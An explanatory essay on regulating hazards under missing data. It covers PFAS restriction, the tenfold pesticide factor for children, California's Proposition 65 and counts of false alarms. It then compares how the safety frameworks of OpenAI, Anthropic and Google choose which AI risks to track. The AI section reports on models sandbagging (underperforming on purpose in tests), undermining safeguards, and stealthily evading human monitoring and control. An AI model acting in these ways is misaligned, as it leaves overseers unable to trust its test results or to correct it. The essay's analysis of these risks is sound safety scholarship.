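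Manufacturers reply that PFAS are too varied to restrict as a class. The class includes gases, liquids and solid plastics, and studies of PFOA are weak evidence about the toxicity of a plastic whose molecules are too large to enter cells easily. This is their stronger objection, but it matters less if the reason for restriction is persistence. They also point out that some uses, such as in medical devices and computer chips, have no good substitute yet. That supports exempting those uses, which a class-wide restriction can do.

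In 2023, five European countries proposed restricting PFAS as a whole class, which covers around 14,000 chemicals (CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*). In March 2026, ECHA's risk committee concluded that existing measures were insufficient and that PFAS "warrant a group‑wide restriction" (Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*). The agency's socio-economic committee, which had supported targeted exemptions in its draft, adopted its final opinion on 19 November (Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*), almost five and a half years after the process formally began. The new law is due in early 2027 (Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026)).

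The breadth of the proposal has had drawbacks. ECHA said in June that its committees had not evaluated eight sectors in detail, including military equipment, explosives and technical textiles, so the Commission will have less evidence when it decides on exemptions for them. The auditors also note that the EU has not started any other PFAS restriction under this process since the proposal. However, it has added a smaller group, acids with chains of 9 to 21 carbon atoms, to a separate law on persistent pollutants, according to Générations Futures' *les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants* (2026).

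Under a strategy published in 2021, the US EPA grouped PFAS by structure and properties and ordered tests on selected members of the groups. EPA head Lee Zeldin promised in April 2025 to carry out a PFAS testing strategy, but Bergeson & Campbell could find no update to the 2021 plan.

Even estimates of the damage depend on which PFAS have been studied. According to The Brussels Times' *'Forever chemicals' pollution may cost EU €440b by 2050*, the European Commission estimated that PFAS pollution would cost about €440 billion by 2050 if nothing changes. That total includes health costs for only a limited number of regulated PFAS, so it counts the health costs of most PFAS as zero. The Food Packaging Forum notes that the study found evidence of exposure to 17 PFAS, while people in Europe could be exposed to as many as 10,000.

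### Mixtures, nanomaterials and polymers

Some hazards escape because regulators test or count the wrong unit. Most safety limits apply to one chemical at a time, but people are exposed to many at once. Toxicologists often add up each exposure as a fraction of its own limit:

exposure₁ ÷ limit₁ + exposure₂ ÷ limit₂ + …

If ten chemicals with the same effect are each present at 20% of their limits, every chemical passes on its own, but together they reach twice the level considered safe. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp showed in 2002 that this can happen in cells. Eight weakly oestrogenic chemicals, each at a concentration too low to have a detectable effect alone, had a clear effect when mixed. The EPA's 2024 water rule included a combined limit for mixtures of four PFAS, but this is among the limits the agency said it would withdraw.

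REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, sets the number of required tests by tonnage, which does not account for the small particle size of nanomaterials. If a company grinds particles 1 micrometre wide into particles 10 nanometres wide, the same weight contains a million times as many particles, with 100 times the surface area. Both changes can affect how the material behaves in the body, but the number of required tests stays the same. Since January 2020, amendments listed by the European Commission have required companies to supply specific information on nanoforms, but the tonnage thresholds have not changed.

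Polymers, which include most plastics, are exempt from registration under REACH, but companies register the smaller molecules used to build them. The usual justification is that polymer molecules are too large to pass easily into the body. But a polymer can break down into smaller pieces, and factories may use other chemicals to make it. PTFE, the non-stick plastic sold as Teflon, is both a polymer and a PFAS, and Huppe names it as a substance that manufacturers do not always have to test for safety. The chemical DuPont found in the tap water in 1984 was PFOA, which it used to make PTFE.

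## Rules that restrict first when data are missing

A regulator that lacks a study on a chemical can set a stricter limit until somebody supplies the study, instead of ignoring the gap or banning the chemical. REACH keeps unregistered chemicals off the market, but sales continue if ECHA later finds a gap in a registered chemical's data. A stricter limit puts pressure on the producer until the gap is filled.

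### Safety factors for missing data

Suppose that rats show no effect from a pesticide at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Toxicologists usually divide this dose by 100, a convention that dates from 1954 and combines the first two factors of ten that the Charleston panel applied to MCHM. If nobody has studied the pesticide's effects on the young, they can divide by a further ten, as the panel did for its missing studies:

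50 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.5

50 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.05

The factor of ten is a convention, and the right factor depends on what the missing study would have found. If young rats also show no effect at 50 milligrams, the limit of 0.05 is ten times stricter than necessary. If they are unharmed only up to 0.5 milligrams, dividing by the usual 100 gives 0.005, so the limit of 0.05 is ten times too high.

The extra factor also changes what a missing study is worth to the producer. Take the invented product that earns $60 million, or $10 million after a bad test result. Suppose it is a pesticide, and that under the stricter limit its maker has to give up most uses and earns only $20 million. A maker that pays $2 million for the missing study, with an 80% chance of a good result, can expect to earn

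(0.8 × 60) + (0.2 × 10) − 2 = $48 million.

The study is now worth $28 million to the maker, whereas under TSCA the same study cost it $12 million on average. But the maker has this incentive only if the stricter limit constrains it. If people's exposure is already below 0.05, the maker loses nothing by leaving the data missing.

### The tenfold factor for children

In 1996 the US Congress wrote such a factor into the Food Quality Protection Act, which governs pesticide residues in food. The act passed unanimously, with support from pesticide manufacturers, paediatricians and environmentalists, according to *Benefits and Risks of Pesticide Testing on Humans* (Needleman, Reigart and colleagues, 2005). In 1993 the National Research Council had reported that infants and children were especially vulnerable to pesticides.

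The act requires a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" to infants and children from their combined exposure to a pesticide. The EPA must apply an additional tenfold margin to allow for harm before and after birth and for incomplete data on toxicity and exposure. It may use a different margin "only if, on the basis of reliable data, such margin will be safe". The stricter limit is therefore the default, which the EPA's 2002 guidance described as a presumption in favour of the tenfold factor.

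In practice the EPA has usually relaxed the children's health safety factor. Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, reviewed EPA documents on 59 pesticides and collected earlier counts by Consumers Union, the National Research Council and GAO. In her own figures, she separates organophosphates, which are insecticides that attack the nervous system, from other pesticides.

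| Count | What it covered | Extra factor for children |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers Union, 2001 | 82 decisions on organophosphates | Tenfold in 13 (16%) |
| National Research Council, 2006 | 59 pesticides | Some factor for 11, tenfold for 5 |
| GAO, 2013 | Decisions from 1996 to 2012 | Tenfold in 22% |
| Naidenko, 2020 | 41 other pesticides, long-term exposure through food | Some factor for 5 (12%), tenfold for 3 |
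| Naidenko, 2020 | 12 organophosphates | Tenfold for 11 |

Naidenko, of the advocacy organisation Environmental Working Group, calls the low rate a missed opportunity to protect children. But a low rate could also mean that the rule worked. If companies run the missing studies to avoid a stricter limit, the EPA will have reliable data and can lawfully drop the factor. The counts do not show how often this happened, or how often the agency dropped the factor on weak evidence.

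When the EPA kept an extra factor for pesticides other than organophosphates, its main reason was uncertainty in the data. It kept one most often for inhalation, for 11 of 27 pesticides. For repeated inhalation of the fungicide chlorothalonil, the agency used a factor of 30: three because even the lowest dose tested had caused harm, times ten because it had to estimate the effects of longer exposure from a short study.

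A gap counts against a pesticide only if the EPA considers the missing study necessary. The agency kept an extra threefold factor for the fungicide thiophanate-methyl because it lacked a study of the developing thyroid, but it had not required a study of the developing brain. The EPA's inspector general wrote in 2006 that the agency's required tests did not sufficiently cover behaviour, learning or memory in young animals, so the EPA could drop the extra factor for a pesticide without anyone having checked for these effects.

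The insecticide chlorpyrifos shows how easily the EPA can drop the factor. In 2015 the agency decided to keep the tenfold factor for all organophosphates because it was uncertain what doses harmed the developing human brain, and it applied the factor to chlorpyrifos in 2016. In 2017 it reversed that decision for chlorpyrifos in a single paragraph, citing an unpublished study by the manufacturer. The study found that the chemical inhibited an enzyme in the nervous system at similar doses in young and adult rats, which is a reason to drop the factor for that effect. It did not settle the EPA's original concern, which was whether lower doses could harm brain development in some other way.

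The EPA can also loosen a limit without changing the factor. In 2019 it proposed basing its limit for the herbicide metolachlor on a rat study from 1981 instead of a dog study from 1989. The no-effect dose rose from 9.7 to 26 milligrams, and the limit rose in proportion, to about 2.7 times its earlier value.

### California's Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which nearly two-thirds of voters approved in 1986, also puts the burden of proof on businesses. It requires the state to list chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. A year after a chemical is listed, any business that knowingly exposes people to it must warn them, unless the business can show that the exposure is low enough to be exempt.

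For a carcinogen, "low enough" means that a lifetime of exposure would cause no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people. For a chemical that harms reproduction, it means 1/1,000 of the dose with no observable effect. A no-effect dose of 50 milligrams gives a threshold of 0.05 milligrams, the same as for the pesticide with the extra factor for children.

A business that fails to warn can face a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty. In a case Ceniceros describes, the plaintiff admitted having no evidence that the exposure was high enough to require a warning, but the court still required the defendant to prove that it was too low. A dissenting judge objected that most businesses would settle even baseless claims because the science needed to defend against them was so expensive, and called this "judicial extortion".

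The rule deals only with missing data about exposure. Businesses don't have to prove anything about exposure until somebody has shown that the chemical is hazardous, at least in animals. A chemical that nobody has tested needs no warning. *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65* (Cranor, 2008) quotes a California deputy attorney general as saying that companies had discovered they could avoid a great deal of trouble by keeping a chemical off the list. Proposition 65 therefore rewards companies for measuring exposure to known hazards, but gives them a reason not to discover new ones.

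### Did California set limits faster?

According to Stanford Law School's account of a 2017 talk by David Roe, the lawyer who drafted Proposition 65, the law led California to set exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals within a few years, many times more than comparable federal laws had produced in decades. Under the federal laws, businesses gained from prolonging scientific disputes, because no limit applied until the government had finished its work. In California, if there was no official limit, a business had to prove in court what level was safe, so businesses began asking the state to set limits.

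Cranor reports that in 1994 California issued about 140 quick estimates of how strongly particular chemicals cause cancer, and used them to set limits. Officials drew on an existing database of animal studies and could assess one chemical per day, whereas a conventional assessment had taken six months to five years of one person's work.

California also had conventional estimates for 74 of the chemicals, and in 86% of these cases the quick and conventional estimates were within a factor of 7.4 of each other. California's conventional estimates differed even more from the federal EPA's. Cranor sat on the committee that recommended the quick method, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

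Roe is probably right that California produced more limits, but they did less than federal restrictions would have done. A Californian limit only determines when a business must warn, whereas a federal restriction can force a product off the market and has to survive challenges over cost and feasibility. Much of the speed also came from the quick method, which a federal agency could use without changing the burden of proof. By 2020 California had set limits for just over 300 of the more than 950 chemicals on its list (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020, *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*). Businesses still had to work out safe levels for the rest themselves.

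### Cleaner products and needless warnings

Many companies removed listed chemicals instead of warning about them. Polsky and Schwarzman describe lawsuits and settlements that reduced lead in taps, hair dye and calcium supplements, and cut diesel fumes from school buses and ports. In interviews reported in Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law*, companies consistently said they would rather remove a listed chemical than post a warning.

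The best evidence of an overall effect comes from industrial emissions. In the law's first decade, emissions of listed chemicals fell about twice as far in California as they did nationwide. Polsky and Schwarzman note that only the listed chemicals showed this larger drop, so California's other pollution rules or a change in its economy is less likely to explain the difference.

Measurements in people are harder to interpret. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, by Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, examined national survey data on chemicals in people's bodies. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that they found levels of PFOS fell by 77%, PFOA by 62% and bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of some plastics, by 15%. Levels also fell outside California. Companies may have changed their products nationwide because of the Californian law, but manufacturers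 were already phasing out PFOS and PFOA for other reasons. Schwarzman has called for chemical laws to require testing before and after they take effect, which would help to separate these explanations.

Proposition 65 has also produced many largely uninformative warnings. Arnold & Porter (2017), a law firm that defends businesses, says that companies often post a warning just to avoid a lawsuit. A sign in a car park is cheap, and a study proving it unnecessary may be expensive, so the business puts up the sign and nobody measures the exposure. But a warning on children's jewellery would drive away customers, so the maker has a stronger reason to remove the lead.

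The Los Angeles Times (2020) found that shoppers had grown used to ignoring the warnings. Lawyers' fees made up nearly three-quarters of the more than $300 million businesses had paid in settlements since 2000. Polsky and Schwarzman, who defend the law, call their article intentionally lopsided and leave a full comparison of costs and benefits to others.

Some disputed warnings are no longer required. California exempted coffee from the warnings in 2019 after widespread ridicule. In November 2023 a federal appeals court struck down the cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, according to Kelley Drye (2023). An earlier ruling in that dispute had held that the state could not force companies to make a controversial statement about their products. When companies challenge a warning on these grounds, scientific disagreement counts against the state, even though the law puts the burden of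 proof on business.

### The case against restricting first

The precautionary principle, in its mildest form, holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. Stronger versions hold that nobody should do something potentially harmful until they have shown it to be safe. Critics worry most about what people lose when the suspected harm turns out not to exist.

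Food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation, is an example. US regulators approved irradiated canned bacon in 1963, but withdrew approval in 1968 after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no more irradiated foods until the 1980s. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, conclude that the suspected danger to consumers was not real. They cite an estimate that irradiating a tenth of US poultry could save up to $50 million a year, though they also argue that better hygiene could prevent much of the same illness.

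A restriction can also push companies towards something equally harmful. Chemical Processing reports that as BPA levels in people fell, levels of a close relative, bisphenol S, rose by 20%. Polsky and Schwarzman acknowledge that Proposition 65 gives companies a reason to replace listed chemicals with unlisted ones, even if no one has shown the replacements to be safe. The rule is stricter on a chemical with bad test results than on one with no test results. Requiring the same data for the substitute would reduce this problem, as would restricting related chemicals together, which the EU is attempting with PFAS.

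The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that regulation can also cause harm, so a principle that forbids any potentially harmful step also forbids many precautions. Taken literally, it would rule out both banning a product and allowing it, so it could not guide anyone.

Nitrites in cured meat posed this problem in the 1970s because they can form carcinogens in the body but also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. Officials decided against a ban and in 1978 required producers to use less nitrite and add compounds that block the carcinogens from forming. According to Hansen and Tickner, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of these carcinogens within a year after a monitoring programme began. Officials could find this compromise because they understood both dangers. When data on one danger are missing, they may not know that they are making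 a trade-off.

Sunstein's objection is strong against a rule that treats every possible harm as a reason to stop, but weaker against the tenfold factor for children, which sets a provisional limit and specifies what evidence would change it. Supporters of such a rule still need a reason to favour one error over the other. One reason is that a producer can usually supply the missing data, whereas the people exposed to its product cannot. That reason fails if no suitable test exists, because the producer then cannot get the restriction lifted.

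### Counting false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments had acted on a danger that proved not to exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that critics had called overreactions. Many came from books and reports written to expose health scares. They then compared each case with reviews by international bodies, national agencies or, failing those, the scientific literature. Their table of all 88 cases gives these totals:

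| Judgment | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Government never regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin, swine flu and a crop disease called Southern corn leaf blight. Saccharin had to carry a warning in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it did not affect people in the same way. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the evidence suggested that the syndrome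 was more common among vaccinated people.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. They show that critics' lists are poor evidence of widespread overreaction, since those lists included acid rain, PCBs and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But the sample contains only cases that somebody complained about in print, so 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong. If a regulator restricted an obscure, harmless chemical and its maker did not object publicly, the case would probably not appear.

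The result also depends heavily on how the study treats missing evidence. Hansen and Tickner classed a case as a false alarm only if they had at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the danger did not exist. Otherwise they left it in the uncertain group, a default that favoured the regulators. Of the 32 cases they classed as either real risks or false alarms, four (one in eight) were false alarms. If all 32 uncertain cases also proved to be false alarms, the share would be 36 out of 64, or more than half.

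A study of regulation can reasonably leave out alarms that governments never acted on, but doing so hides some of the harm that false alarms do. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism reduced vaccination in Britain, even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Cambridge Network criticises the study for leaving out such alarms and for relying on its authors' judgment of how confident scientists were. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

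The fact that a risk was real also does not prove that the response was proportionate. The study counts asbestos in schools as a real risk, but that does not show whether removing it was worth the cost. Two of the four false alarms had little to do with restricting a product, since one led to a vaccination campaign and the other to a decision to plant more corn.

To estimate how often precaution proves mistaken, researchers would need a list of restrictions chosen without regard to whether anyone later complained. Mazur came closer to this by studying 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. But he was looking for early signs that separate true warnings from false ones, and not all warnings lead to restrictions.

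## How AI safety frameworks choose which risks to track

An AI developer has to decide which risks its safety framework covers before it can decide what to do about missing evidence. The law sets the tests that chemical companies must run, but AI developers have mostly chosen for themselves which dangers to look for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest account of how a developer chooses. It sets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure the risk.

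### OpenAI's five criteria

The framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI reserves its strictest treatment for Tracked Categories. An ability belongs on this list if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable chain of causes by which the most advanced AI could lead to severe harm |
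| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat model (an account of who or what would cause the harm, and how) ends in severe harm |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using other tools, such as those of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy |

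Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can count a risk as measurable before a test for it exists, as long as the company is able to build or adopt one. In practice OpenAI seems to apply a higher standard. Its announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the tracked areas as ones that already have "mature evaluations".

A model's score on expert questions about growing a virus, for example, tracks the potential for harm only if the answers bring people closer to making a weapon. Some risks depend less on a model's abilities than on how millions of people use it, or on how several models interact. These risks may fail the criterion even if each model is easy to test.

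Measurability depends on the tools available for judging a risk, unlike the other four criteria, which mostly concern the risk itself. A new test can therefore put a risk on the list even though the risk has not changed.

OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework for these criteria. Meta's framework, published in early 2025, focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

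### What each status requires

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. It tests every model the framework covers before deployment and compares the results with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would make an existing kind of threat significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and promises to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

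The duties also differ between tracked areas. A model that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement triggers only tighter security. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

OpenAI can make an ability a Research Category if it does not meet the criteria for tracking but might still contribute to severe harm. The company promises to work on threat models and tests for these categories, publish summaries of its findings where feasible, and review the evidence periodically. It sets no threshold at which a Research Category alone would delay a model, and no deadline for developing the tests.

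### Why OpenAI left some areas out

OpenAI lists five Research Categories and handles persuasion outside the framework altogether. Its reasons vary:

| Area | Reason for not tracking it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings, and there are large physical barriers to building a weapon | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |
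| Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | The threat model is not mature enough | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked area |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | The threat model is not mature enough | Move it to the tracked list |
| Sandbagging: deliberately underperforming in tests | No separate reason | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
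| Undermining safeguards | No separate reason | Require safeguards that withstand it, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked area |
| Persuasion | It does not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and needs solutions across society | Other OpenAI policies |

OpenAI says that some Research Categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. It does not say which categories belong to which group, but sandbagging and undermining safeguards probably belong to the second. A model that sandbags, or hides its abilities, would make the tests in every tracked area less reliable.

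Risks in the autonomy categories are hard to measure because researchers must be able to describe how a model acting alone would cause severe harm before they can say which abilities to test or what score should worry them.

OpenAI gives two separate reasons for no longer tracking nuclear risks. Physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, suggest that the risk from AI is lower than it might seem. Secrecy also prevents OpenAI from finding out how large the risk is, although government weapons laboratories have the relevant knowledge. OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological risks under its previous framework, when the same secrecy applied, so the new criteria probably explain the change better than any new information about the danger.

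The criteria can also exclude a risk that OpenAI could measure well. Suppose AI companions made millions of people lonelier. Surveys might show this clearly, but because the harm would build up slowly, it would fail the last criterion unless there was no feasible remedy.

### Anthropic's choice of AI research

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets thresholds in four areas. The first two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The third covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, such as AI companies that rely on their own models. The fourth covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security.

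Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples of such fields, but for now it evaluates only AI research. It gives three reasons: AI research probably suits current models, it is "more tractable to assess" than work in other fields, and speeding it up could quickly bring about all the other threats. Ease of measurement is therefore only part of the explanation, since the third reason would justify starting with AI research even if every field were equally easy to test.

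Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google both have one. Their tests show that developers can measure a model's cyberattack ability, so the difficulty of measuring it does not explain why the policy lacks a threshold. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society address other concerns.

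Even AI research has been hard to assess. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. For the second condition it looks for a doubling in the rate of progress. Suppose that developers normally triple their computing power and also triple the efficiency of their algorithms in a year. Together these give a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one:

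9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic compares the observed or expected rate of progress with two others: the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI, and the rate it would expect without such help. Nobody can observe the second, because AI now helps with the research. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

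Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic based the decision on the overall rate of progress and expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement concerns a single model. Anthropic had chosen this field partly because it was easier to assess, but it still relied on forecasts to decide that it had met the threshold.

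### Google's two levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not list measurability as a condition. Google considers a wide range of risks, then chooses the areas where its early research suggests that severe or significant harm is most likely. It has settled on four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, for which the threshold is still exploratory
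- AI research and misalignment

Google includes nuclear weapons, which OpenAI left off its list of tracked risks. Google sets a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it would help people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale. A company can therefore commit to a nuclear threshold without having a test for every step in building a bomb, though it may be harder to tell whether a model has reached that threshold.

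Google's Frontier Safety Framework was originally built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added a lower set, called Tracked Capability Levels. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post updated at the time, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say these should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. The names are confusing because OpenAI uses "tracked" for its highest-priority risks, while Google uses it for the lower of its two levels.

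So far only two areas have a Tracked level. For weapons, it applies to a model that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. For misalignment, it applies to a model whose stealth and awareness of its situation are high enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model at the Tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. At the higher, critical level, Google must also produce a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk enough. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes separate assessments of the model against the Tracked and critical levels for weapons.

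By default, Google treats a model that has reached neither level as posing an acceptable risk. The framework sets no levels for dangers outside the four areas, so those dangers cannot change its judgment of a model. But Google continues to look for other areas, reviews the framework at least once a year, and has separate safety policies for other harms.

### Risks that the law added

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that AI companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. These rules have since made companies consider risks that their own frameworks left out.

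In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how the company complies with the Californian and EU rules. The new framework covers loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's thresholds of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

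OpenAI's list of risks includes manipulation, though the company is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. It does estimate the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has three tiers for loss of control and calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. A model in the top tier is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is evading human control, so the failure of OpenAI's measurements would itself be a sign of danger.

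OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The company announced in August 2026 that it would update the framework, but in September it was still applying the 2025 thresholds.

### Looking for risks nobody has listed

A framework that tracks a fixed list of risks can miss a danger that nobody suspected when the company wrote the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, made the search for unknown risks one of its five main elements. The 2025 version does not include that search among its four main elements, though OpenAI says it updates the list of tracked risks periodically and when it learns something significant.

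In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in other safety-critical industries. The median score was 18%, and most companies scored close to zero on identifying unknown risks.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A company could search carefully for new risks without describing the search, or describe a search it rarely does. SaferAI also chose its own demanding criteria, under which a company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve frameworks would score only 52%. Several companies, including Anthropic and Google, have revised their frameworks since the study. The low scores are good evidence that the published commitments had gaps, but they do not show how much danger those gaps created.

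Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks also vary in the risks they cover. However, covering more risks would not solve every problem. In 2024, before OpenAI adopted its five criteria, Kasirzadeh identified six measurement problems in safety frameworks. Kasirzadeh gives the example of models that are dangerous only in combination. Adding a risk category for them would not help if companies still tested each model separately.

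One remedy is to leave the list of risks open to additions. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template on the website of the evaluation group METR, has four fixed risk categories but also includes an instruction for developers to identify any additional risks that a particular model's abilities create. This at least makes someone responsible for looking for other risks, even if no test exists for what they find.

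### The case for measurable triggers

A promise to hold back dangerous models is worth little if nobody can tell when it applies. If a company promised not to release a model that was "too autonomous", staff who wanted to release one could argue that it didn't qualify, and outsiders could not show that the company had broken its promise. A threshold tied to a test makes such a promise harder to evade, especially if the company sets the threshold before seeing the results.

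Anthropic set one threshold too early. Its first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In 2024 it concluded that replication at the level it had chosen did not require those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further evaluation.

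OpenAI's experience with a model called Astra shows how a measurable threshold can prompt a company to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools and paused many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold, making it the first OpenAI model given that status.

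Besides the threshold, OpenAI cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason for slowing down. The slowdown included a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August. The company said it needed an approach broader than the Preparedness Framework. Still, a vague promise about cyberattacks would probably not have led to such specific and expensive measures.

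Developers also have limited staff and time. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get enough attention. If a framework covered every possible harm, developers might give the most dangerous ones only a routine check. A company may still address risks outside its framework, since all three companies have other policies for other harms.

### How strong is the case?

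The argument against vague triggers is strong, but tests are not the only alternative. For misalignment, Anthropic recommends that developers argue in detail that their models will not cause a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks this argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models notice more often than Anthropic believes that they are being tested. Outsiders can dispute individual claims, even though no single test would settle whether the whole argument is right.

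Such arguments constrain a company less than a test does. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for its policy decide whether an assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only in some cases, such as when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold.

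Measurable triggers are not fully binding either, because the company still decides how to respond when a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. The company may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry if other companies do not.

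Limited attention justifies keeping the list short, but not choosing risks by how easy they are to measure. Suppose a measured risk has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, for an expected loss of 100 lives. Another risk could kill as many people but has no good test, and estimates of its probability range from 0.1% to 5%, for an expected loss of 10 to 500 lives. The second risk may deserve more attention, yet a measurability criterion would keep it off the list. The wide range makes research on it valuable, but until that research is finished, the company has no duty to restrict the model over this risk, as it would for a tracked one.

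A company's other policies do not always make up for leaving a risk out of its framework. For persuasion, OpenAI points to limits on political uses of its products, investigations of misuse and support for laws on labelling AI content. These may well work better than a test before release, because much of the harm depends on what people do with the model. But OpenAI does not say that any of them sets a level of danger at which it would have to withhold a model.

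OpenAI's plans for dealing with sandbagging offer a way to act without a reliable test. If OpenAI cannot get a model to show its full ability, it may assume a cautious upper limit on that ability, much as toxicologists use a stricter dose limit when a study is missing. This works because OpenAI already has thresholds to compare the assumed ability with, so it would not work for a risk that has no threshold.

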